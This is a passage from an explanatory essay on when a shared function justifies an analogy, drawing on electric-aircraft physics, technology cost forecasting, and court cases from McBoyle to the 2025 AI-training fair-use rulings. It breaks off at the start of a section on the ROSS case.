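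| the best lithium cells made for aircraft | 450–500 |
| jet fuel | 12,000 |

Jet fuel holds at least 60 times as much energy per kilogram as a car's battery pack. The difference in useful work is smaller because electric motors waste less energy. If an electric propeller turns 80% of the stored energy into useful work and a jet engine turns 35% of it, the fuel still provides about 25 times as much useful work per kilogram.

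These figures aren't enough to decide the question, however. Petrol holds about as much energy per kilogram as jet fuel, so carmakers faced much the same gap between fuel and batteries, yet they have sold millions of electric cars. Three features of driving make a heavy battery acceptable: carrying its weight on a road takes little extra energy, a typical trip is short, and the driver can stop to recharge.

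A plane has to use energy to hold its weight up. A road vehicle carrying an extra 100 kilograms on level ground needs about 10 newtons more push, because the rolling resistance of its tyres is roughly 1% of the weight on them. An airliner that can glide 18 metres for every metre it descends needs about one eighteenth of the extra weight, or 55 newtons. A heavier plane also needs stronger wings and landing gear, which add more weight. And an airliner gets lighter as it burns fuel, whereas a battery doesn't get lighter as it discharges.

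A simple formula gives the distance that a battery-powered plane can fly at a steady height:

R = (e/g) × η × G × b.

Here e is the energy in each kilogram of battery, g is the strength of gravity, η is the share of the energy that becomes useful work, G is the number of metres the plane can glide per metre of descent, and b is the battery's share of the total weight. Suppose a good car pack, at 200 watt-hours per kilogram, makes up 30% of an airliner's weight. With η at 0.8 and G at 18, the range is about 320 kilometres. Airliners also have to carry a reserve for delays and diversions, and half an hour of flying at 500 kilometres an hour would use 250 kilometres of that range. Even if batteries could make up the plane's entire weight, it would fly less than a fifth of the way from London to New York.

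So the critical difference is how much energy each machine needs to carry weight, which can't be inferred from their shared function. Passengers want both machines to get them where they are going cheaply and safely. From that, an engineer can work out that the battery must hold enough energy for the trip, but not how heavy it can be.

The conclusion is true of some planes. In 2020 European regulators certified the Velis Electro, a two-seat trainer that flies for about 50 minutes on batteries. A flying lesson is short and ends where it began, so it avoids most of the problem.

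### When nobody knows how the target works

The checks on stopping and batteries relied on knowing how planes fly. People often want an analogy most when the target is so new that they lack this kind of knowledge.

Bartha's tests are least demanding when we know little about the target, because a critical factor counts against an argument only if we know that the target lacks it. This is acceptable only because passing the tests makes a conclusion worth investigating, not probable. Philosophers disagreed in a similar way about Thomas Reid's argument for life on other planets. Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets, while Susan Stebbing found it suggestive in 1933 because Reid had claimed so little.

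Finding several sources that support the same conclusion, as textbooks on reasoning advise, helps less than one might expect, because the sources may all differ from the new case in the same important way. In 1900, someone who wondered whether a flying machine could run on batteries would have found plenty of encouragement. Electric cars were common in American cities, electric launches carried passengers on the Thames, and in 1884 two French officers had flown an airship, *La France*, around a circuit of about eight kilometres on battery power. But none of these vehicles needed battery power to stay up, as a flying machine would. A road held up the cars, the river held up the launches, and hydrogen held up the airship. The sources shared this feature despite their many differences, much as all of Kim's green samples of jade were jadeite.

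That person could still have worked through the first three steps of the procedure, which concern only the source. Asking why batteries suited a launch would have put "the water bears its weight" on the list. It would also have suggested asking anyone building a flying machine what would hold it up and how much power that would take.

Medical researchers are often in this position when they test a drug on animals. They don't know every way a mouse differs from a person, and one purpose of the tests is to reveal reactions that no theory predicted. They treat a good result in mice as a reason to try small doses on a few volunteers, not to start selling the drug.

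Sometimes the features on the list are easy to check even though the mechanism is hard to understand. Most spectators at the early air displays couldn't have explained how a wing works, but they could see that flying took skill and that pilots who made mistakes died. That was most of what they needed to know for the argument about licences.

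## Forecasting one technology's course from another's

Forecasts are easier to judge than answers to policy questions, such as whether governments should license pilots. If someone predicts a new technology's price or sales from an older one's, others can wait a few years and compare the prediction with the outcome. Forecasting is therefore a good way to test whether a shared function is a sound basis for comparison.

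### Experience curves

Manufacturers usually get better at making things as they make more of them. Many forecasters describe this with an experience curve, on which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total ever made, doubles. The formula is

C = C₀ × (X/X₀)^(−b),

where C₀ is the cost when cumulative production is X₀, C is the cost when it reaches X, and b determines how steep the curve is. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The percentage fall per doubling, called the learning rate, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b).

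Solar panels are the usual example. Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, put solar's learning rate at about 34%, using installed capacity as the measure of production. Each doubling then multiplies the cost by 0.66, which makes b about 0.6. In 2025 the world had 2,392 gigawatts of solar capacity, and a large new solar plant cost an average of $667 per kilowatt. The curve predicts:

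- at 4,784 gigawatts: $667 × 0.66 = $440 per kilowatt
- at 9,568 gigawatts: $440 × 0.66 = $290 per kilowatt

The world added 511 gigawatts in 2025. At that pace, the next doubling would take nearly five years and the one after it more than nine, so the yearly savings would shrink even if the learning rate stayed the same.

The learning rate is less stable than the formula suggests. Dardour and colleagues' regional estimates for solar ranged from 15% in Brazil to 49% in Europe. Higher production lowers costs, but lower costs also increase sales. Prices can also fall for reasons that have little to do with learning. Solar panel prices fell by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese manufacturers had built so many factories that competition left them with very thin margins.

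### Nuclear and solar power

A new technology has no history to fit a curve to, so forecasters have to borrow a learning rate from an older one. They could choose one with the same function. But technologies that all generate electricity have had very different histories, as Dardour and colleagues found:

| | What it does | Change in cost, 2010–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| large batteries | store electricity | −95% |
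| solar panels | generate electricity | −89% |
| onshore wind | generates electricity | −71% |
| bioenergy | generates electricity | −3% |
| hydropower | generates electricity | +41% |
| geothermal | generates electricity | +53% |

The figure for batteries is the cost of installing them. The others are levelized costs, which spread the cost of building and running a plant over all the electricity it produces. In 2010, someone using solar costs to forecast geothermal costs would have expected a huge fall, but geothermal costs rose by a large amount. Battery costs would have been a much better basis for forecasting solar costs, even though batteries don't generate electricity.

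Nuclear power contrasts even more sharply with solar. The investment bank Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026) puts unsubsidised electricity from large new solar plants in the United States at $40 to $98 per megawatt-hour, and from new nuclear plants at $175 to $255. The nuclear range comes entirely from two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

The gap is smaller under other assumptions. The US Energy Information Administration's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) estimates about $88 for nuclear and $58 for solar, for plants that open in 2031. These figures subtract tax credits only for the technologies that still qualify.

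The costs of the two technologies have also moved in different directions. Lazard's average cost for American solar fell by 81% between 2009 and 2026. The Belfer Center's *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* describes how the cost of building reactors rose sharply in the United States and France from the 1970s to the 1990s. So a forecaster who expected nuclear power to get cheaper with experience, as solar later did, would have been wrong even about whether costs would rise or fall.

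However, Lazard's average cost for American solar power rose from $36 in 2021 to $69 in 2026. The bank attributes the rise to higher capital costs, interest rates, tariffs and supply problems. Companies kept installing panels throughout those years, so an experience curve would have predicted a further fall.

Nuclear costs haven't risen everywhere either. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, found that construction costs in China have been declining since 2000. According to Deep Policy Lab's *Nature Comment* (2025), they attribute this to China standardising its designs, making more of the components at home and coordinating its industrial policy. The B1M, which covers the construction industry, reports that China builds reactors for about $2 per watt, while France typically pays around twice that and the United States as much as $15.

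China has built reactors of the same design as Vogtle's, so the physics can't explain the difference in cost. Comparing reactors by mechanism is therefore not enough to predict what one will cost. A forecaster also has to know how people will build it.

### Complexity, customization and unit size

Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, proposed that some technologies get cheaper faster than others because of differences in how complex their designs are and how much builders have to customize each unit for its site or users. They compared 12 low-carbon technologies. According to IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university, they argue that highly complex technologies are very hard to simulate or to test in a laboratory, so improving their designs takes a long time.

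A solar panel is simple and nearly identical wherever it is sold. A nuclear plant has many interacting parts, and its builders often have to adapt it to local ground, cooling water and safety rules. An LED bulb resembles the solar panel in both respects, although it uses electricity rather than producing it.

This classification fits the Chinese reactors fairly well, because standardizing a design means customizing it less. But the Chinese case also shows that customization is partly a choice, so nuclear power has no fixed place in it. Another weakness is that Malhotra and Schmidt explained past cost trends, and with only twelve technologies, several other explanations might fit equally well. They warn forecasters that a complex, customized technology may improve much more slowly worldwide than it did in the few places that adopted it early.

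*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) divides energy technologies by unit size, which is easy to measure. "Granular" technologies come in many small, cheap units, and "lumpy" ones come in a few large, expensive units. A solar panel produces roughly 400 watts in strong sun and a large reactor about a billion, so it takes some 2.5 million panels to match one reactor at full power. Panel makers therefore have far more opportunities to notice a mistake and correct it in the next unit.

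Wilson and colleagues found that technologies with smaller units tended to have higher learning rates, and that those with cheaper units tended to spread from 1% to 50% of their market faster. The chart *Demand technologies show high learning rates*, from the United Nations' climate panel (IPCC), shows a similar pattern for learning rates across 41 technologies.

The grouping puts technologies with different functions together. The granular end includes solar panels, electric bicycles and smart thermostats, and the lumpy end includes light rail and equipment that captures carbon dioxide from power stations. Nuclear power and flue-gas desulphurisation, which removes sulphur from power-station smoke, had the worst learning rates in the study. Both got more expensive as the world built more of them, although only nuclear power generates electricity.

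But unit size explained only about a third of the variation in learning rates and 22% of the variation in speed of adoption. Cars are fairly small units, yet they spread slowly because countries had to build roads and people had to reorganise their lives around driving. Wilson and colleagues also say they left out other influences, such as how profitable a technology is for its buyers.

Concentrated solar power is a harder case for both classifications. Its mirrors heat a fluid, usually to drive a steam turbine, so a plant is large and complicated. Yet Dardour and colleagues give it a learning rate of 37%, slightly above that of solar panels. The mirrors themselves are small and nearly identical, so how we classify the technology depends on whether we count the plant or the mirror as the unit. The same is true of solar panels, since a solar farm can be as large as a power station.

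The cost of concentrated solar power has fallen by 72% since 2010, less than the cost of solar panels. A high learning rate produces large savings only if production keeps doubling, and the world has just 8.4 gigawatts of concentrated solar power. So a forecaster has to predict how much people will build as well as the learning rate.

### Structured analogies

Forecasters often don't have a curve, so they ask what happened in similar cases. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested whether experts do this better with a set procedure. They gave experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, and asked which of several outcomes had occurred. The conflicts included a hostile takeover of a telephone company and a dispute between two countries over water from a dam.

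Some experts simply made a prediction. Others first listed as many similar cases as they could, noted similarities and differences, rated each case from 0 to 10 for similarity and matched its outcome to one of the options. The researchers then took the outcome of the highest-rated case as the forecast.

Experts were right 32% of the time without the procedure and 46% of the time with it, compared with 28% for random guessing. Accuracy was 60% when experts could think of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one, though this comes from only 23 forecasts. In the 22 forecasts where experts overruled their own analogies, they were right 25% of the time, whereas predicting the outcome of their closest analogy would have been right 45% of the time.

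These results suggest that rating overall similarity can be useful when the rater knows the question and has thought about the differences. They don't show that experts should look for cases with the same function, because the study didn't compare different kinds of similarity. One expert likened the telephone takeover to a bank takeover and rated the similarity 8 out of 10, because the issue was the same and only the industry differed. The cases match in relational structure, since telephone companies and banks do different jobs. But a match that sounds sensible isn't necessarily reliable, since only one of the 12 forecasts that the procedure produced for the telephone takeover was right.

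None of the eight cases involved forecasting a technology's costs or sales, and the researchers didn't assign experts to the two methods at random. The procedure also did worse than unaided judgment on one conflict, a pay dispute between nurses and their employers.

### Sales of new electronics

A company that is about to launch a product has no sales figures for it, so it may look at how earlier products sold. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales*, tested this on American consumer electronics, using the Bass model, a standard description of how a product spreads. In its yearly form, the number of new buyers is

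p(m − Y) + q(Y/m)(m − Y),

where m is the number of people who will ever buy the product and Y is the number who already have. The first term covers people who buy without waiting for others, and p is the share of remaining customers who do so each year. The second covers people who copy earlier buyers, and q measures how strongly they do.

Suppose m is 10 million, p is 0.02 and q is 0.4. In the first year nobody has the product yet, so 0.02 × 10 million = 200,000 people buy it. In the second year 9.8 million potential customers remain. Of these, 196,000 buy on their own initiative and 78,400 copy the first buyers, for a total of 274,400. Sales keep growing until the shortage of new customers outweighs the copying.

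Goodwin and colleagues estimated p and q for 23 products launched before 1995, such as fax machines and camcorders. They used these values to forecast sales of 21 later products, including digital cameras and smartphones. To find the earlier product most similar to each later one, they compared 13 attributes. Several described function, such as whether the product was mainly for recording pictures, live conversation or entertainment. Others included price, portability and launch date.

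The table gives the average error as a percentage of a product's average yearly sales.

| Source of p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| one earlier product, picked at random | 69% |
| the most similar earlier product | 65% |
| average of the five most similar | 53% |
| average of all 23 | 53% |
| the best single product, picked with hindsight | 30% |

Picking the most similar product was not significantly better than picking one at random. For DVD players, the most similar product gave an error of 113%, compared with 27% for the average of all 23 products. The last row shows that a good match usually existed, but the researchers couldn't find it with their measure of similarity.

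Averaging helped because individual products' peculiarities partly cancelled out, and five or six products gave most of the benefit. In Green and Armstrong's study, by contrast, pooling all the experts' analogies lowered accuracy from 46% to about 40%. Perhaps the experts' ratings reflected what mattered in each conflict, while a fixed list of 13 attributes gave irrelevant ones too much influence. Goodwin and colleagues suspected that irrelevant attributes had weakened their own measure.

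Function did provide some information. In a separate analysis of the earlier products, those meant for entertainment had higher values of q, so their buyers seem to have copied one another more. But forecasts that took this into account were no better than the plain average. The researchers also examined 54 products in five groups, ranging from farm equipment to household appliances, and found no significant difference in p or q between the groups after allowing for factors such as launch date and market size. Products within a group seemed to vary as much as products in different groups.

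A shared function therefore looks like a poor way to choose the one product whose sales curve a forecaster will copy. Managers have sometimes forecast well this way, as when a satellite television company predicted its subscriptions from those of cable television, but Goodwin and colleagues note that the published test of that forecast had only five observations.

### Reference classes

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people planning a project think too much about its details and too little about how similar projects turned out. They recommended starting with a reference class, a group of comparable past cases, and looking at how their results were distributed.

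Green and Armstrong retell a story about Kahneman, who was on a team designing a course on decision making for Israeli schools. The team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the member who knew the most about such projects how other teams had done. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The reference class was teams doing the same job, so shared function was a very good guide to how long the work would take.

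Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned the idea into a procedure for planners. They choose a class of finished projects, work out how far each one exceeded its budget and adjust their own estimate to match. In 2002 he and his colleagues published figures for 258 transport projects. Rail projects cost an average of 45% more than planned, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. All of these projects were for moving people and goods, but their overruns differed so much by type that the class "transport projects" can show planners that they should expect to overspend, but not by how much.

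Another difficulty is that the narrower classes overlap. A planned railway tunnel is both a rail project and a tunnel. If engineers estimate that it will cost £1 billion, the record of rail projects suggests £1.45 billion and the record of tunnels suggests £1.34 billion. The tunnel also belongs to the class of projects run by its city, which may have a much better or worse record. The logician John Venn noticed in the nineteenth century that any case belongs to many classes with different statistics, and philosophers now call this the reference class problem.

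The problem is worse for new technologies. Several companies are developing small modular reactors, which they hope to build largely in factories. Such a reactor can be classed as a power station, a nuclear plant or a factory product. Power stations include everything from solar farms to geothermal plants, so that class gives almost no guidance on cost. American nuclear plants suggest that the cost will be high and may rise, Chinese ones that it will be lower and fall, and factory products that it will fall steeply.

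The size of small reactors gives less reason for optimism than the word "small" suggests. On the scale Wilson and colleagues used, where each step is a factor of ten, a large reactor is more than six steps above a solar panel, and a small 300-megawatt reactor is only about half a step below the large one. Lazard estimates the cost of electricity from three small-reactor projects at around $214 per megawatt-hour, but calls the estimate highly illustrative.

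Narrowing the class until every member closely resembles the new case may leave too few cases to forecast from. Based on suggestions from industry experts, Lazard assumes that Vogtle's second new reactor cost about 30% less than its first. That would be a large gain from learning, but two reactors are too few to fit a reliable learning curve. Forecasters can choose a better class by asking which features affect the thing they want to predict, as in any argument from analogy, and by testing which classes gave good forecasts in the past.

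### Market size and displacement

In their test, Goodwin and colleagues worked out m, the size of the market, from the new products' actual sales. They didn't take it from the earlier products, pointing out that two products can spread in the same way and still have very different numbers of customers. A company making a real forecast wouldn't have those sales figures, so it would have to estimate m from surveys, population figures or managers' judgment.

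Shared function is useful for forecasting one technology's course from another's. Someone forecasting the market for solar panels can start with how much electricity people already buy from all suppliers. The same figure would be a sensible starting point for nuclear power, even though the costs of solar and nuclear power have moved differently.

Function also shows what a new technology is likely to displace. Dardour and colleagues estimate that renewable power saved the world about $480 billion in fossil fuel in 2025. They assumed that, without renewables, each country would have met the same demand by running more coal and gas plants. The comparison depends only on both solar panels and coal plants supplying electricity, but the estimate also depends on guessing the substitute correctly. Brazil, for example, accounts for $32 billion of the saving, although it has few fossil-fuel plants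 and would have had to build many more.

How narrowly forecasters describe the function still matters. Electricity at noon is a poor substitute for electricity after dark, so the EIA warns against judging power plants by their levelized costs alone. It also estimates the value of each plant's output to the grid, based on what that output would displace. For 2031, it expects solar and onshore wind to cost about the same in the United States, but it projects far more new wind capacity because wind power is worth more in some regions.

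The market for an older technology can also be a misleading guide to the market for its replacement. Someone in the 1950s who estimated future demand for jets by counting the passengers on Atlantic liners would have been right that jets would replace the liners, since by the end of the decade more people were crossing by air than by sea. But the estimate would have been far too low, because most people who fly across the Atlantic today would never have spent five days on a ship.

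## How courts treat things that serve the same purpose

Judges often have to decide whether a rule made for one thing also covers another that does the same job. Unlike forecasters, they usually can't check later whether they were right, but they have to explain their decisions, so court opinions are a good place to see how much weight people give to a shared function. One of the best-known examples is about whether a rule for cars also covered a plane.

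### The stolen plane

In 1926 William McBoyle ran a commercial airport in Galena, Illinois. According to the government's evidence, as summarised by Judge Phillips (1930) in *McBoyle v. United States*, McBoyle persuaded his pilot, A. J. Lacey, to steal a plane from a company's field elsewhere in the state. McBoyle altered its serial number, gave Lacey $150 and told him to fly it to Texas. Lacey got as far as Guymon, Oklahoma. McBoyle then tried to fool the police by swapping the stolen plane for one of his own of the same make, but Lacey crashed the second plane in Kansas on the way. The two men had exchanged coded telegrams, which McBoyle said were about liquor.

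A jury convicted him under the National Motor Vehicle Theft Act of 1919, which made it a crime to knowingly take a stolen motor vehicle across state lines. He got three years in prison and a $2,000 fine. Congress had defined motor vehicles as cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails".

McBoyle's lawyers argued that a plane was not a vehicle. They also relied on *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), an old rule of interpretation under which a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things like those listed. The judges therefore had to decide whether a plane is the same kind of thing as a car.

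Phillips, writing for the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, based his answer on function. A plane moves under its own power and carries passengers and freight, so it "serves the same general purpose" as a car. He read the Act as covering motorboats too. The word "automobile" already covered every passenger vehicle that drives on land without rails, so he also thought the closing phrase had to add something else.

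The Supreme Court reversed the decision in *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). Justice Holmes accepted that "vehicle" can mean something that travels by land, water or air, and that Congress had sometimes used it more broadly. But in everyday speech, he wrote, the word makes people think of something moving on land, and everything Congress had listed ran on the ground. Planes were well known by 1919, yet nobody had mentioned them in the debates on the Act. Holmes admitted that thieves are unlikely to read the statute first, but he still thought people should have fair warning, in words they understand, of what the government will punish.

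Holmes said that the Court should not extend the Act "simply because it may seem to us that a similar policy applies". He did not say that cars and planes differ in any way that matters to theft, and a similar policy probably did apply. Congress had acted because a thief could drive a stolen car into another state, where police from the first state had no authority to follow, and a thief with a plane could do the same even faster.

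McBoyle's case therefore involved two conclusions about planes. The comparison with cars is good support for the first, that Congress ought to punish people who take stolen planes across state lines. The second, that Congress had already done so, depended on the words of the Act and how people understood them. Malt and Johnson's experiments with strange sweaters and boats suggest that function alone doesn't determine what people call a thing. Congress added aircraft to the statute in 1945, fourteen years after the Supreme Court's decision, and boats in 2006.

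### A phone in a pocket

McBoyle's case was about the meaning of a word, but in 2014 the Supreme Court had to decide how far to extend a rule that judges had made. American police usually need a warrant to search someone's belongings, but not to search a person they have just arrested. In 1969 the Court justified this exception by the risk that the person might reach for a weapon or destroy evidence. Four years later it held that officers don't have to show that either risk was present in a particular case, and allowed a search of a cigarette packet from an arrested man's pocket.

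Police in California stopped David Riley for driving with an expired registration, found two guns under the hood of his car and took his smartphone. Photographs and videos on the phone connected him with a gang and a shooting, and he was sentenced to 15 years to life. The phone had been in his pocket, like the cigarette packet, and people store much the same things on phones as in wallets, diaries and address books. The federal government argued that searching a phone's data was "materially indistinguishable" from searching such objects.

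In *Riley v. California* (2014), the United States government argued that searching all the data on an arrested person's cell phone was "materially indistinguishable" from searching physical items such as a wallet or purse. Chief Justice Roberts replied that this was like saying the same of a ride on horseback and a flight to the moon. Both get a person from one place to another, but he saw little else to justify grouping them together.

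Roberts's comparison of a horse ride to a moon flight doesn't show that police need a warrant to search a phone, since the two are alike for some purposes. He argued that applying the rule to phone data would "untether" it from the reasons for it. Nobody can use data as a weapon, and once the police have the phone, its owner can't delete anything from it. Someone else might erase it remotely, but officers can switch the phone off or put it in a bag that blocks radio signals. Roberts asked what justified the search of a cigarette packet and whether the same was true of a phone, which is close to checking Bartha's prior association.

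Roberts also found a difference in how much the searches intrude on privacy. The older cases involved brief searches of the few things a person can carry. He wrote that a person would have to drag a trunk around to carry as much on paper as a phone can store, and the Court had already required a warrant to search a trunk. His conclusion applied only to the phone's data. Officers can still check for a razor blade between a phone and its case, because the original reason for the rule applies to the phone as a physical object.

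Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but found it odd that police can read the list of calls on a paper phone bill in someone's pocket, yet need a warrant to read the same list on a phone. The two records serve the same purpose and reveal the same information. Alito still saw no workable alternative. An officer can't know how much a phone contains before searching it, so a rule for phones in general has to fit what most phones contain.

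### Patents and the way a thing works

Patent law has an explicit test for deciding when two inventions count as the same, and shared function is only part of it. Inventors define their inventions in written claims, and a rival could often avoid the exact words by changing a detail. *A Normative and Positive Analysis of the Scope of Doctrine of Equivalents* (Glitzenstein, 1994) traces the courts' response to this problem back to an 1853 dispute over railway coal cars. Winans had patented a car shaped like a cone with the end cut off. The shape spread the load so well that the car weighed only about a quarter as much as its coal, while older cars often weighed as much as their cargo. A rival measured one of Winans's cars and built an octagonal version. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the octagonal car could infringe the patent if it was close enough to a circle to work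 in the same way and get the same kind of result.

The modern test comes from *Graver Tank Mfg Co v. Linde Air Products Co*, a case about flux, a material used in welding. Justice Jackson (1950) applied the rule that a product outside the literal words of a patent claim can still infringe if it does substantially the same thing, in substantially the same way, with the same result. The patented flux contained calcium and magnesium, which both belong to the chemical family named in the claim. The rival flux replaced the magnesium with manganese, which doesn't belong to that family. But chemists testified that the two metals react similarly, earlier patents had used manganese in fluxes, and the two products made the same kind of weld. The Court upheld the finding of infringement.

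Under the function-way-result test, a patent holder can't win just by showing that another product serves the same function. The product must also work in substantially the same way. Someone with a patent on a spring mousetrap can't use it to stop the sale of glue traps, because glue traps catch mice in a different way.

A product can also avoid infringement because it works differently, even when it falls within the words of a patent claim. George Westinghouse had patented a train brake that let air from the train's main pipe into the brake cylinders. Boyden's brake did this too, but with a different arrangement of valves. In *Westinghouse v. Boyden Power Brake Co.* (1898), the Supreme Court found no infringement, even if the claim could be read to cover Boyden's brake. The Court compared Boyden to someone who has broken the letter of a statute but not acted against its purpose. Lawyers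 now call this the reverse doctrine of equivalents. Molinaro (1989), in *Pennwalt Corp. v. Durand-Wayland, Inc*, gives a later example. A battery electrode matched the description in a patent but did a different job, so the court found no infringement.

Patent judges have a particular reason to care about mechanism. A patent is a reward for inventing a way to do something. If it covered the function itself, the inventor of the first mousetrap could stop everyone else from selling a better one. This reason doesn't apply to a legislator who wants to protect children from mousetraps, and who could reasonably regulate spring traps and glue traps under one law or two.

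Jackson held that whether two materials are equivalent can vary. He wrote that "things for most purposes different may sometimes be equivalents", and that two things equal to a third may not be equal to each other. Tversky later made a very similar point about countries: Jamaica is similar to Cuba, and Cuba to Russia, but Jamaica is not similar to Russia.

Glitzenstein objects that the test only restates the problem. It identifies what to compare, but gives judges no way to tell when two functions, ways or results are "substantially the same". This is a serious weakness because the answer depends on how broadly people describe the way a thing works. A car and a propeller plane work in the same way if the description is "an engine turns something that pushes backwards on the surroundings", and in different ways if the description mentions roads or air.

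Expert witnesses can help judges with one question Jackson thought important, whether people skilled in the field would have known that one ingredient could replace the other. But he also mentioned the lack of evidence that the rival had developed its flux independently, though independent development wouldn't make the two fluxes any less alike chemically. Glitzenstein points out that considering this could lead to a strange result, in which a copied product infringes but an identical one developed independently doesn't.

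Courts have also disagreed about whether to compare inventions as wholes or part by part. According to Molinaro, the appeals court that specialises in patents used both methods until 1987, when it chose part-by-part comparison in a case about fruit-sorting machines. The patented sorter tracked the position of each piece of fruit. The rival machine had nothing that did this, so it did not infringe, however similar the machines were overall. The Supreme Court adopted the same approach in 1997. It also acknowledged that the function-way-result test may suit mechanical devices but is often a poor guide for other products.

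Comparing part by part keeps judges from overlooking a missing part when the general resemblance is strong. It doesn't fully answer Glitzenstein, since judges still have to decide whether each part has a close enough counterpart.

### Same activity, same risk, same regulation

Financial regulators often defend comparisons by function with the slogan "same activity, same risk, same regulation". The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates them, based its 2023 framework for crypto-assets on this principle. If a firm takes people's money and promises to return it on demand, regulators want it to follow the same rules whether its records are in a bank's database or on a blockchain. Otherwise firms could escape the rules by changing their technology, much as the builder of the octagonal coal car tried to escape a patent by changing the car's shape.

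Money market funds illustrate why regulators consider what a product is used for. These funds buy short-term debt, and for years many Americans used them like bank accounts, expecting to get back every dollar they put in. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, one large fund that held its debt could no longer pay the full dollar. Investors rushed to withdraw money from similar funds, as depositors do in a bank run, and the US Treasury issued a temporary guarantee. The funds were legally different from banks, but someone who knew how customers used them could have predicted the danger of a run.

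The slogan works only if the same activity brings the same risk, and sometimes it doesn't. Suppose a bank and a finance company both make car loans. The bank lends money that its depositors can withdraw at any time, while the finance company lends money from shareholders, who can't ask for it back. If many borrowers stop paying, the bank may face a run, but the finance company's shareholders simply lose money. Borrowers need the same protection from both lenders, such as a clear statement of the interest rate, but rules that protect depositors make sense only for the bank.

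Fernando Restoy, then head of the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, argued in 2021 that rules for activities can't fully replace rules for particular kinds of firm. Some risks come from how a firm combines activities. A bank is vulnerable to runs because it both takes deposits and makes long-term loans, and neither activity would cause a run without the other. So regulators who know what service a firm offers may still need to know how the firm funds it.

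### Electronic documents

Comparing things by function has probably worked best in the law of electronic commerce. By the 1990s, many countries had laws that required contracts or records to be in writing, to carry a signature or to be originals. Because these laws were written with paper in mind, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law published a model law in 1996 to help countries adapt them. It used what the commission called the functional-equivalent approach. The drafters identified the purpose of each requirement and accepted an electronic record that served it.

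| Requirement for paper | What an electronic record has to do |
|---|---|
| in writing | stay accessible, so that people can refer to it later |
| signed | identify the person and show that they approve of the contents, by a method reliable enough for the purpose |
| an original | give reliable assurance that nobody has changed the contents since they were final |

This is more precise than calling an email and a letter "documents" or "communication". Each row names one job, and a judge can check whether a particular record does it. The mechanism matters only if it affects how reliably the record does the job, so the same law can cover methods invented after 1996.

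The approach assumes that someone can list every purpose the paper served. This is hard because paper does some useful things that nobody designed it to do. For instance, whoever holds a bill of lading, a document for goods sent by sea, can collect the cargo. Only one person can hold a paper original at a time, so a trader who sells it can't sell it again to someone else. An ordinary computer file can meet all three requirements in the table and still be copied many times. A further UN model law in 2017 therefore required a reliable way to identify the one electronic record that counts and keep it under one person's control.

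Legislators have also excluded some documents from laws that let electronic records replace paper. The American law on electronic signatures, passed in 2000, doesn't apply to wills or to papers that must accompany dangerous goods. A firefighter at a crashed lorry can read those papers without a password or a working battery.

### Schoolchildren and language models

Recent copyright cases have raised the question of whether an AI model learns from books the way a person does. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled, two days apart, on whether companies can train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on books without the authors' permission. American law allows some unlicensed copying as "fair use". Of the four factors judges weigh, the two that mattered most in these cases were whether the copying was "transformative", meaning that it had a new purpose, and how it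 affected the market for the original.

Levi, Chiruvolu and colleagues explain in *Fair Use and AI Training* that both judges found the training highly transformative because its purpose differed from that of the books. Authors write books for people to read, and the companies copied them to train models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup compared training to the way people read books, absorb their themes and style, and later write something new, according to Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026).

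The authors suing Anthropic feared that its models would produce a flood of competing books. Judge William Alsup thought this was no different from complaining that "training schoolchildren to write well" would lead to an explosion of competing works, and he did not think copyright law was meant to prevent that sort of harm. Judge Vince Chhabria criticised this reasoning in the Northern District of California's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). He called the analogy "inapt" because a single person can use a language model to generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the time it would take to write them.

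Neither judge thought that authors should be able to sue a school for teaching children to write, but they disagreed, in effect, about the reason. One possible reason is that copyright protects only an author's own expression, so authors have no right to be free of competition from new works that don't copy it. If so, the number of new works doesn't matter. Another is that schoolchildren do little to weaken the incentive to write, since they take years to learn and most never publish a book. If that is the reason, a language model's speed and scale could be critical. Chhabria clearly held the second view, writing that the main purpose of copyright law is to preserve people's incentive to create.

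Chhabria is right that the analogy can't settle the question. Someone who thinks competition is acceptable only when it leaves the incentive to write intact can accept everything Alsup said about schoolchildren and still object to the models. Alsup could still be right about copyright law, but he needed an argument that didn't depend on the analogy.

Chhabria thought the answer also depends on evidence about particular markets. He expected AI to hurt sales of typical romance and spy novels more than sales of classic works of literature, and he wasn't sure about memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them. He ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors in his case had offered no evidence that its models would dilute the market for their books.

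No appeals court will review Alsup's comparison in that case, because Anthropic settled. Alsup had refused to excuse the company for building a permanent library of books downloaded from pirate sites, whatever it did with them afterwards. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that a judge approved the $1.5 billion settlement in July 2026, about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 works.

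### The ROSS case

The first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training dealt with a much simpler system, a search engine for lawyers built by ROSS Intelligence. A user typed in a legal question, and the engine searched about ten million court opinions and returned relevant passages. To train it, ROSS had a contractor prepare some 25,000 memos that paired legal questions with passages from opinions. The contractor based the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that editors write for Westlaw, a rival service owned by Thomson Reuters.

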